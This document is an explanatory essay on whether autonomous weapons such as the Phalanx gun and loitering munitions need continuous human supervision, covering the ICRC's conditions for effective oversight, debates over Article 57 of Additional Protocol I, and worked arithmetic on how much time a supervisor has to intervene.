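# Continuous human supervision of autonomous weapons and the chance to intervene

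## What it means to supervise an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets by itself once a person has activated it, and it does not need artificial intelligence to do so. Most existing autonomous weapons follow simple rules, such as firing when the radar detects an object of roughly a given size, at a given speed and heading. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, surveyed these weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). It cited a count of 49 types, most of which protect ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, and found that human operators supervised almost all of them in real time and could divert them or switch them off.

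People disagree about whether someone must watch an autonomous weapon for as long as it can attack. Some argue that this is necessary because otherwise nobody can stop the weapon when it behaves in a way its users did not foresee. Others argue that constant watching is often impossible, because the weapon acts too fast or is out of contact, and that limits set in advance can serve the same purpose.

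One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. The manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), gives a firing rate of 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, so at the higher rate the gun can empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. It has two main modes. In manual mode, the gun's computer finds and tracks a threat and displays a recommendation, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer runs the whole sequence, which the US military fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* (GulfLINK) lists as search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease-fire. The operator sits at a panel near the gun or in the ship's combat information centre, and in this mode does not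 need to touch anything.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, processing and acting that any autonomous machine runs through. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot complete the cycle without a human act, as with the Phalanx gun in manual mode. A person is *on the loop* if the machine completes the cycle by itself while that person watches and can stop it, as when an officer sits at the panel with the gun in automatic mode. People are *out of the loop* if the gun is in automatic mode and nobody is at the panel, or if somebody is at the panel but could not realistically intervene.

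The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out-of-the-loop weapons, because engineers often design such weapons for situations where human oversight is impossible or impractical. The ICRC classes air-defence weapons with automatic modes as human-supervised. The Phalanx has an off switch on both accounts, but the ICRC's label depends on whether the switch exists, while the label in *Warfare* depends on whether a person could use it in time. *Warfare* also describes the difference between the two categories as generally one of degree.

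An assurance that a human is on the loop means little unless we know how many seconds that human has to intervene. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) makes the same point from an ethical perspective, arguing that being on the loop does not entail being able to intervene. Having a supervisor also does not make the weapon less autonomous. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, depends on what the weapon can do without further human intervention, and an operator-supervised gun meets that definition.

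### Watching throughout, checking now and then, setting up in advance

Here, continuous supervision means that a person watches the weapon for as long as it can attack and has a working means of stopping it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the operator's controls and displays as serving both purposes, since they let the operator monitor the weapon and override it. An operator may have only one of these abilities. With live video but no command link, they can't stop the weapon, and if they have an off switch but no display, they have to guess when to use it.

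Periodic checking is weaker than continuous supervision. If the officer leaves the panel and checks it every ten minutes, he will catch a persistent fault, such as a misaligned radar, but miss any engagement that begins and ends between checks. With a gun that can empty its magazine in 21 seconds, he could easily miss them all. For some weapons, periodic contact is the most that is feasible. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), mentions remote submersibles and stealthy unmanned aircraft, whose operators may give them wide latitude because even regular communication is difficult.

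Control is even weaker when it is exercised only at activation. The officer chooses the mode and the conditions of use, switches the gun to automatic and walks away. This is still a form of control. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort the available measures into controls on the weapon's parameters of use (target type, area, duration), controls on the environment (keeping civilians out of it) and controls through human–machine interaction, which include supervision. They recommend combining all three.

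They don't stop at activation because the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, and the user does not choose the specific target, time or place. An officer who switches the gun to automatic at nine in the morning has approved a description of a target, and the gun will shoot at whatever fits that description at noon. Boulanin and colleagues write that supervision matters when circumstances change and "invalidate planning assumptions". This is a reason to have someone who can step in at noon, but not yet a reason to have him watch the panel continuously from nine if an alarm could fetch him.

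### What an operator can do, and until when

Intervention covers any human act after activation that vetoes, aborts, redirects or switches off the weapon. For the ship's gun the options look like this:

| Form | What the operator does | What is left of it once the gun has fired |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Forbids an engagement before it starts | Nothing for this target; the operator can still veto the next |
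| Abort | Breaks off an engagement under way | Keeps the remaining rounds in the magazine; those in the air fly on |
| Redirect | Turns the weapon to another target or sector | Changes where later rounds go |
| Deactivate | Switches the weapon off or takes manual control | Prevents further engagements |

Nobody can recall a shell, so the last chance to prevent harm from each round the gun fires comes at nearly the moment of firing. With some other weapons, that chance can come after launch, possibly many minutes later. If a missile still accepts commands in flight, its operator may be able to divert or destroy it. With a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that searches an area for a target, the operator can have every option in the table until the final dive, provided the link holds.

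Stopping can also be dangerous. The ICRC points out that an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot has lost track of the situation. If the ship's crew switches off the gun over a doubtful radar track that turns out to be a real missile, they lose their last defence when the missile is seconds away. The supervisor therefore has to judge both whether the weapon is working as intended and whether stopping it is safer than letting it continue.

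### Three conditions for supervision to work

Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*. In direct control, by contrast, a human constantly operates the machine, and in shared control, human and machine divide the functions. For example, the pilot of an armed drone picks the target while software may fly the aircraft. Civilian operators often use supervisory control where communication delays rule out closer control, such as in outer space or deep under the sea.

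According to the ICRC, effective on-the-loop supervision requires the operator to have continuous situational awareness, meaning up-to-date knowledge of what the weapon is doing and what is around it. The operator also needs enough time to override the weapon, deactivate it or take back control, and a mechanism for doing so, either physical controls or, if the weapon is remote, a permanent communication link.

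Having two of these does not make up for lacking the third. Suppose the gun is in automatic and starts tracking a friendly helicopter returning to the ship.

- Take away awareness. The officer has half a minute and a working switch, but his display shows an incoming missile. He has no reason to press the switch, so he doesn't.
- Take away time. The officer recognises the helicopter at once and his hand is on the switch, but the gun opens fire before he can press it. The ICRC notes that supervised air-defence weapons have shot down friendly aircraft in just this way.
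- Take away the mechanism. The officer recognises the helicopter with half a minute to spare, and the panel has failed. He gets to watch.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. An operator who has stopped following events needs time to catch up, which leaves him less time to act. Sometimes one decision removes two conditions. In UNIDIR's example, a commander who wants to surprise the enemy may value radio silence above an operator's ability to monitor the weapon. Radio silence prevents the operator from both receiving information and sending a stop command. Even when all three conditions are met, an operator can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

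The ICRC calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but it also says that they are "no panacea". One remedy it suggests is a safeguard that always alerts the operator and leaves enough time for a human to intervene before the weapon attacks. That might suit a loitering weapon that can wait an hour, but a guaranteed pause could prevent a gun designed to hit missiles in their last seconds of flight from firing in time.

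A further difficulty in the ICRC's account is that a supervisor has to know roughly what the weapon will do next to judge when to step in, and that requires a predictable environment. Supervision therefore works best on predictable weapons, even though people propose it as a remedy for unpredictable ones.

### Where unpredictable behaviour comes from

Predictability, which concerns what a machine will do in given circumstances, is easy to confuse with reliability, which concerns how often it fails. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. It may reliably go off whenever something heavy enough presses on it, and its process is predictable because anyone can state the rule by which it works. But the outcome is unpredictable, because whoever lays the mine doesn't know who will step on it or when. This is true to some degree of every autonomous weapon, including the ship's gun.

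A weapon's predictability depends on more than its design. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) describes the demand that military AI both do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) reports that how far operators can anticipate a system varies with their capacity to understand it and with the environment around it. A crew that has run a gun for years on the open sea may find it more predictable than a new crew using the same gun off a crowded coast.

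For supervision, the useful question about each cause of unpredictable behaviour is whether a watcher could see it coming.

A supervisor can sometimes tell that a weapon has malfunctioned. A dead radar is usually obvious, but a coding error that mislabels one kind of aircraft may have no visible effect until that aircraft appears. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects such latent failure modes in AI-equipped weapons because self-driving cars have them. Even when there are signs of a failure, the supervisor may not believe them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, according to UNIDIR, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

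The watcher has a better chance when the system is in an unfamiliar environment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A watcher who notices the desert can expect more errors, but still won't know which ones. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that data problems of this kind lead to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

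Enemy deception is harder to handle because the enemy is trying to keep the operator from noticing it. Jamming is usually obvious, since the picture or the link goes dead, which removes one or two of the three conditions. Spoofing feeds false signals to a sensor while everything still looks normal. Whether the operator notices depends largely on having another source of information that the enemy has not also fooled. The newer Block 1B version of the Phalanx adds an infrared sensor and, according to RTX's *Last line of defense*, control stations that let operators track and identify targets visually before engagement. A decoy that produces a convincing radar echo may not look much like a missile on that screen, but an operator who sees only the radar picture is relying on the same false data that directs the gun.

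Supervision is probably hardest when autonomous systems interact. UNIDIR argues that operators can only infer feedback loops between complex systems, not detect them directly, and may not realise the loops exist if they lie outside the operators' mental model of how the system works. It points to the "flash crashes" of financial markets, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another at a speed that made things worse. If two ships are side by side with their guns in automatic mode, the officer on each ship watches only that ship's gun. Both guns may be following their rules correctly, and the officers' panels may not show what the two guns are doing together.

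The remaining case is learned behaviour that a system's designers cannot explain. Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing out its rules, and even its developers cannot fully interpret the numerical parameters that result. Wood and Rebera argue that users of such weapons may therefore not know what mistakes could occur, or why, and so cannot set limits to guard against them. A supervisor also gets no warning from inside the system, but he may still recognise a mistake when it appears. In Wood and Rebera's example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human looks at the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The ICRC notes that image-recognition systems make mistakes a human never would, which arguably helps the supervisor, because he can spot such mistakes at a glance. But he needs time to look. The human in the example had time because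 the software only gave advice. If the same software controlled the gun, it might fire before anyone could check.

In most of these cases, then, the supervisor sees the first outward sign of a fault rather than the fault itself. Whether he can act in time depends on the *intervention window*, the time between that sign and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. If the window is long, an alarm or a periodic check might be enough to bring someone to the switch, and constant supervision seems unnecessary. If it is very short, even someone who is watching constantly may be too late. We therefore need evidence on whether continuous supervision is necessary for intervention, or whether someone who was not watching all along could still step in. We also need evidence on whether it is sufficient, so that a person who does watch all along will manage to stop the weapon.

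## The argument for constant supervision and the main replies

The case for continuous supervision runs as follows:

1. The people who activate an autonomous weapon cannot foresee everything it will do.
2. Circumstances change between activation and attack.
3. Some errors show only while the weapon is operating.
4. A person who is watching can recognise some of these errors and stop the weapon before it does harm.
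5. So someone must watch the weapon for as long as it can attack.

The four premises show at most that watching would sometimes help. To conclude that a human must watch the weapon constantly, supporters need two more premises. The first is that nothing less demanding, such as an alarm that calls the operator or a timer that switches the weapon off, would help as much. The second is that watching prevents more harm than it causes, since a supervisor will sometimes stop a weapon that was acting correctly. Much of the disagreement is about these two premises.

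### How strong the premises are

Premise 1 is a matter of degree. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2020), autonomy puts distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) borrows a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to judge how much distance is too much. A commander controls an outcome if some order of his would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. An officer has less control when he releases a weapon over a city full of soldiers, civilians and enemy machines than when he switches a ship's gun to automatic on the open sea, because only at sea can he be fairly sure that the situation resembles the ones he has in mind.

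Premise 2 can hold even if the weapon works as designed. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering weapon, can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack the enemy radars it finds. Suppose that in the seventh hour the enemy drives a mobile radar from an empty field into a hospital yard. The Harpy would attack the radar there. Anyone could have foreseen that radars move, but nobody could have known when the weapon was activated where this one would be hours later.

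To support premise 3, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. These examples support the premise less than they seem to, because researchers found the errors by deliberately trying to fool the systems, before anyone was at risk. A stronger reason to accept the premise is that nobody can test a weapon against every possible battlefield, so some errors of this kind will probably be discovered only in combat.

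The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do on average could still make some that a person would easily catch. On this account, a human supervisor is useful because his errors differ from the machine's, which requires him to look for himself.

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), distinguishes fast automatic reasoning from slower deliberate reasoning, which needs attention and is easily disrupted by stress or hurry. People who reason automatically jump to conclusions and are prone to automation bias. A supervisor reasoning this way may mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or a man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats for a fighter. If the machine has already labelled the man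 a target, a hurried supervisor will probably accept the label.

ICRAC therefore argues that human supervision requires much more than someone watching who can stop the weapon. Under Sharkey's guidelines, the commander or operator must know the target area fully when the attack begins and be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since planning. They must think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate on the target, and have a quick way to suspend or abort. Sharkey rejects supervision in which the human can only veto, because the attack then goes ahead unless someone objects, whereas the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

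### Article 57 and the duty to call off an attack

The legal version of the argument relies on Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of international armed conflicts. The article requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Supporters of supervision argue that someone has to be watching, because nobody can call off an attack over something they have no way of learning.

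Subparagraph 57(2)(b) does not say to whom the grounds for stopping an attack must become apparent, whereas 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that Switzerland and several other delegations disliked the wording of 57(2)(a) because it might burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations nevertheless wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of a whole chain of people. If it is enough for any of them to notice, the person need not be at a screen. A passing pilot who sees an ambulance beside the target would suffice, provided that his warning reaches someone who can stop the weapon.

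Jensen does not think a person is required. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it, and that future weapons may perform it as well as people or better. On that reading, it could become "apparent" to the weapon itself that it must cancel the attack. This might work for the radar in the hospital yard if the Harpy carried an up-to-date map of hospitals. It doesn't work for a weapon that has mistaken a school bus for a military vehicle, because the error that makes it necessary to cancel the attack also prevents the weapon from recognizing that need. A second source of information, human or not, would have to catch the error.

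Even if a person must be able to cancel an attack, it's unclear that a person must keep watching it. A duty to cancel when a problem becomes known does not by itself require anyone to look for problems. But the duty would mean little if a commander could escape it by never looking. Supporters of constant supervision fill this gap with Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of experts restated the law for cyber operations, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. Jensen, one of those experts, quotes this passage and infers that operators must ensure that the autonomous system can exercise constant care. The same passage can therefore support a demand for either a human watcher or better software.

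The legal scholar David Akerson argues for human control on the ground that autonomy separates the force that owes constant care from its ability to exercise that care, as reported in Hua (2020), *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. Hua replies that the treaty never defines constant care and that it is far from clear that the law sets any minimum of human control. Hua also notes that the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over how to use their resources.

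If the duty to watch depends on feasibility, it also depends on what the force chose to buy, since a navy that orders a weapon without a data link has made watching infeasible. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, so the navy can't treat the missing link as outside its control. The most defensible reading is probably that someone who can stop the weapon must have a way of learning that it should stop, which doesn't by itself require anyone to watch it continuously.

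### How much ability to intervene the law requires

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland tries to work out how much human intervention is enough. By intervention he means the direct acts of using a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. He separates these from the wider controls that armed forces apply, such as weapons reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, doesn't specify how much intervention there must be. People bear the burden of complying with the law, so McFarland infers that they must at least be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they would normally have.

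That ability requires the responsible people to have enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power over the weapon to change what it does as circumstances change. McFarland suggests treating how much of each they need as a problem of risk management. The user of a manual weapon mainly has a duty to operate it in a certain way, but an autonomous weapon's control system does part of the operator's job, and the responsible person watches for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely. Some risks are specific to autonomous weapons, including software that fails in situations its developers didn't design for, and "runaway failure", which becomes possible if nobody can intervene.

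On McFarland's account, supervision should increase with the risk. A ship's gun in automatic mode needs more supervision near a busy airport than in mid-ocean. He also accepts that autonomy may make intervention less necessary, or less possible, without making a forbidden outcome more likely. His argument therefore supports continuous supervision only where nothing less would reduce the risk enough, which has to be shown for each weapon and each use.

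### A human fail-safe whose form varies

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single rule for all weapons, but they start from a stricter default. They give the human three roles. As a fail-safe, the human prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. The human also ensures that someone is accountable for violations of the law, and that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

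How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm need more control because they are harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt Sharkey's five-level scale and would require the top two levels unless states agree on an exception.

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it | Sharkey's verdict |
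|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere | Ideal |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere | Acceptable if the person can deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Targets known and mapped in advance; people as targets only where there are no civilians | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can override it | Purely defensive weapons that attack objects | Unacceptable |
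| 5 | A program attacks on the basis of goals set at activation | Almost nowhere | Unacceptable |

Continuous supervision, as defined here, is level 4. Sharkey considers it too little control for any weapon, and Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it too little for most, so neither supports it as a general remedy. People who want strong human control often want someone to approve each attack.

The exception at level 4 is also odd, because it allows mere supervision for some of the weapons that give a supervisor the least time to intervene. It covers guns like the Phalanx. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that defence against sudden attacks may require a response faster than human reactions allow. They suggest special displays, for example with colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile, but they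 accept that people may be unable to follow some defensive functions. The exception is easier to justify by the gun's targets than by the supervisor's ability to catch mistakes, because a weapon that attacks only incoming shells and missiles endangers few people as long as it identifies them correctly.

### Missiles and mines that nobody watches

Armed forces fire missiles that nobody can steer in flight, and they leave mines unsupervised on land and at sea for long periods. McFarland cites both as examples of weapons that are tolerated even though nobody can intervene. If these weapons can be lawful, there can't be a legal duty to supervise every weapon after release.

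Supporters have a good answer for most homing missiles, because a person picks the target before launch and the missile locks on to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini put such missiles at level 1, along with a salvo that divides up a line of tanks an operator has already identified. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise defines autonomous weapons to exclude those that merely lock on to a pre-defined target. A person has already made the decision that a supervisor would check, and usually little can change during a short flight.

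Britain's Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one mode, the operator draws a "kill box" and the missile searches it and picks a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this borderline but refuse to make it an exception, because the weapon appears to make the targeting decision. As evidence, they point out that an earlier version had only this mode and didn't fit the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because rules of engagement are orders for a particular campaign and can be stricter than the law. The episode therefore doesn't show that the air force thought the original missile unlawful.

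Mines are a harder case still, since nobody picks the target and the wait can last for years. But they are an awkward precedent for the critics, because their history gives little support for leaving weapons unwatched. The ICRC describes how states first restricted mines that their victims set off, then agreed to ban anti-personnel mines entirely because of their indiscriminate effects. Other mines remain lawful under certain conditions, which for some types include self-destruction or self-deactivation.

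Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, ask how far the already limited human control in current practice should shape expectations for the future. Past tolerance of such limits is some evidence of what the law has allowed, but weaker evidence about weapons that search for longer, over larger areas and for more kinds of target. The objection still succeeds against step 5 as stated, so supporters have to restrict that step to weapons for which enough can change between a person's last decision and the impact.

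### Weapons too unpredictable to use at all

Critics reply that people shouldn't use a weapon they wouldn't dare to leave alone. The ICRC's paper gives this reply a legal basis. Because the user doesn't choose the specific target, commanders must ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. The ICRC also wants states to ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. If a weapon passes these tests, the supervisor seems to have little left to catch. Hua, following the legal scholar Alan Schuller, accepts that if a weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable, no further human control is necessary while it operates.

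Supporters can answer that a weapon may pass the tests and still go wrong, so people still need a way to stop it. The ICRC asks commanders to account for reasonably foreseeable changes, but this does not cover the unforeseeable ones. For the weapons it would permit, the ICRC wants effective supervision and timely intervention as well as limits.

Hypothetical numbers help show where each side is right. If a weapon attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements and its supervisor catches half of these errors, the rate falls to one in 2,000, which is a clear improvement if the supervisor doesn't also stop too many correct attacks. If a weapon attacks a wrong target once in 50 engagements, the supervisor would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors to bring the rate down to one in 1,000. A commander who activates this weapon is risking civilians' lives on the assumption that the supervisor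 will catch that many. The critics are right that supervision shouldn't make an otherwise unacceptable weapon acceptable, at least not without very good evidence about how well supervisors perform.

Hua goes further and argues that human control could make some future weapons worse. A weapon that learns might process far more information than its operator, so an override would replace a better judgement with a worse one. Hua calls learning weapons unpredictable by definition, which seems to conflict with a test of reasonable predictability. But we can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps, just as we can expect the Go program AlphaGo Zero to beat a human without knowing its moves. The comparison is limited because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and compliance with humanitarian law has neither. When Hua wrote, deep learning in targeting systems only advised human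 operators, so the argument is about weapons that might exist in the future. Even so, supporters of constant supervision can't assume that an override prevents more harm than it causes.

### Limits that might make watching unnecessary

Another reply is that users should confine the weapon so tightly that it can do nothing unacceptable. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks a conscientious commander would deploy an autonomous weapon only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning the attack.

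Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that control at the planning stage works for targets that planners know about and can map, but not for targets that turn up later. The enemy can drive a radar into a hospital yard after planners have set the area where the weapon may operate. An area without civilians may still contain protected people, because soldiers may surrender or be wounded, and the law then forbids attacking them. For weapons that target people, Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a human to approve each attack, even in a desert or on the high seas. McFarland's runaway failure is another difficulty, because a limit that depends on the weapon's own software may fail together with the weapon.

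Yet they write that limits alone would be enough if the area were so small and the time so short that the targeting decisions could be reliably traced to human operators. Supporters of constant supervision who grant this accept that limits can replace it in some cases. The remaining dispute is about how tight the limits must be and how reliably they hold.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, offer a military version of the reply. They argue that demands for meaningful human control assume machines with little autonomy and amount to micromanagement. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. But they say mission command also includes monitoring the situation and assessing progress. This trust depends on competence and a shared understanding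 of the task, and they judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. The Harpy, for example, will keep looking for radars even if the reason for its mission has disappeared, a change that a good lieutenant would notice.

### A supervisor who is there to take the blame

One worry is that a nominal supervisor protects the institution and nobody else. If a sailor has two seconds to stop a naval gun and it shoots down an airliner, the inquiry will ask why he didn't press the button. The commander can say that a human was on the loop, and the manufacturer that its gun had an off switch. Amoroso and Tamburrini share part of this worry. They expect faster offensive weapons to reduce human supervision to a formality that leaves "only the illusion of meaningful human control".

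Criminal law would give the sailor some protection, because a court would generally need to find intent or knowledge to convict him of a war crime, and a man misled by the display had neither. But an inquiry, a newspaper or a promotion board can blame him without establishing intent or knowledge.

Supporters answer that this sailor was never usefully supervising the gun. He did not meet Sharkey's conditions because he had no time to deliberate. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require displays that operators can understand, an explanation of why the weapon is about to attack, and training in how it is likely to fail. This is a fair answer, but it implies that if nobody can meet the conditions for a fast gun, the navy should stop counting the sailor as a safeguard and either give up the automatic mode or hold someone else responsible for it.

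The person responsible could be the officer who switched the gun to automatic, or one of the people who ordered it into battle. Jensen points out that the duties in Article 57 extend to all levels of command. But these people can plead premise 1, because the less anyone could foresee about the weapon, the harder it is to hold anyone responsible for activating it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the result an accountability gap, and supervision by a sailor who has two seconds to intervene doesn't close it.

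### What argument alone can settle

Argument can show that requiring human supervision of every weapon throughout its use is too strong a rule, since even strict supporters make exceptions for missiles locked on to a chosen target and for weapons used under very tight limits. It can also show that a duty to cancel attacks means little unless someone can learn that an attack should stop. But it can't settle what Article 57 requires for autonomous weapons, and states disagree about this. SIPRI (2023) reports that the interpretation of humanitarian law for these weapons remains unclear or disputed in some respects, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, still asks what the duty to verify targets requires when a weapon selects them.

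The remaining questions are largely empirical. Premises 1 and 2 are safe in general, but how much they matter depends on the weapon, the place and the hours between activation and attack. Premise 3 supports supervision only if an error becomes visible early enough for the supervisor to act. Assessing premise 4 requires comparing the share of errors that real supervisors catch with the share of correct attacks that they wrongly stop. To show that someone must watch throughout, supporters need evidence that a watcher catches errors that an alarm, a periodic check or a built-in limit would miss.

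## How much time a supervisor has to intervene

Arithmetic can settle part of this before anyone tests a real supervisor. A person prevents a wrong attack only if the *supervision delay*, the time he and his equipment need to stop the weapon, is shorter than the intervention window. The delay is a sum:

supervision delay = notice + understand + decide + act + transmit + stop

Suppose a ship's gun is in automatic mode and its computer relabels a friendly aircraft as a missile. The officer supervising it takes 4 seconds to notice the new label, 8 to work out that it is probably wrong, 3 to decide to stop the gun and 1 to press the switch. The signal arrives almost at once because the gun is on the same ship, and the gun stops within another second. The total delay is about 17 seconds, so if the gun would have opened fire 20 seconds after the label changed, the officer saves the aircraft. If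 he needs 15 seconds instead of 8 to work out that the label is wrong, the delay is 24 seconds and he is too late to save it.

These figures are invented, and real delays vary with the person, the display and the workload. An officer who averages 17 seconds can still miss a 20-second window, because the same officer may take 12 seconds one day and 30 the next. The relevant measure is therefore how often the delay exceeds the window.

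Continuous supervision mainly shortens the time it takes to notice a fault. An officer who looks at the panel every ten minutes takes five minutes on average to notice one, and up to ten. An officer who watches constantly should also understand the fault sooner, because he already knows what else is in the air. But watching doesn't speed up the signal or the machinery, and the remaining delay can matter a lot if the weapon is far away and the link is slow.

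The time a supervisor needs to understand a problem is the hardest to put a limit on. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives examples from outside the military. At Three Mile Island, the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to trace the source of strange instrument readings. The officer at the gun has an easier job, because he only has to know that the gun has picked the wrong target, not why, but he still has to be fairly sure before he switches off the ship's last defence.

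### A missile coming over the horizon

For a ship under attack by low-flying missiles, the curve of the Earth limits how long the window can be. A missile that skims the waves stays hidden from the ship's radar until it comes over the horizon. The greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can see it is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. Geometry alone would give a factor of 3.57, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further.

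A ship's radar antenna 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 92 seconds. At 800 metres per second, it takes about 35 seconds.

The officer gets only part of that time. Suppose the radar and its computer need 10 seconds to establish a track, and the gun has to open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away. That leaves the officer about 75 seconds with the slower missile and 22 with the faster one. His delay is 17 seconds, so in the faster case he can just about check the gun's assessment.

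A defence that reaches further can leave the officer less time. Suppose an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second has to hit the slower missile 15 kilometres from the ship. The interceptor needs about 17 seconds to get there, and the missile covers 5 kilometres in that time, so the ship has to launch when the missile is 20 kilometres away. After the 10 seconds for tracking, the officer has about 15 seconds to object, or longer if he can still destroy the interceptor in flight. Against the faster missile, the ship would have to launch before its radar could detect the missile.

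All of these figures hold only if the error is visible as soon as the track appears. If the computer tracks a friendly aircraft correctly for a minute and then mistakes it for a missile at a distance of 5 kilometres, the officer's time to intervene starts only then. At 300 metres per second, the aircraft reaches the 2-kilometre mark in 10 seconds, which is less than the 17 seconds the officer needs.

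A navy can gain some time by placing its radar higher. Raising the antenna from 20 to 40 metres adds about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 10 against the faster one. A radar on a helicopter at 1,000 metres could detect either missile from about 140 kilometres, which gives nearly eight minutes against the slower one and nearly three against the faster, provided that the helicopter is in the air and its data reaches the ship promptly.

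Legislators could also give supervisors more time by requiring weapons to wait before firing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. ARI based the number partly on research into how quickly drivers grasp a traffic situation, and describes it as the low end of what might work. The officer in the example above needs 11 seconds to understand and decide, so 5 seconds wouldn't be enough.

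During a 5-second pause, a missile flying at 800 metres per second comes 4 kilometres closer. ARI would exempt defensive systems that must respond without any delay, and would let commanders seek a waiver for others. So the rule would not cover a gun like the Phalanx, whose supervisor is most likely to run out of time.

### Stopping the second wrong attack

Often nobody could have prevented the first wrong attack, because that attack is the first visible sign of the fault. The supervisor can still prevent the next ones. Counting from the first wrong attack, the number a weapon makes before he stops it is roughly

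wrong attacks ≈ firing rate × supervision delay

up to the number of shots the weapon carries. If it fires once every 5 seconds and the delay is 30 seconds, it makes six wrong attacks. If it carries 40 missiles, the supervisor has prevented 34 more. If it carries four, he has prevented none, because the weapon ran out before he got to it.

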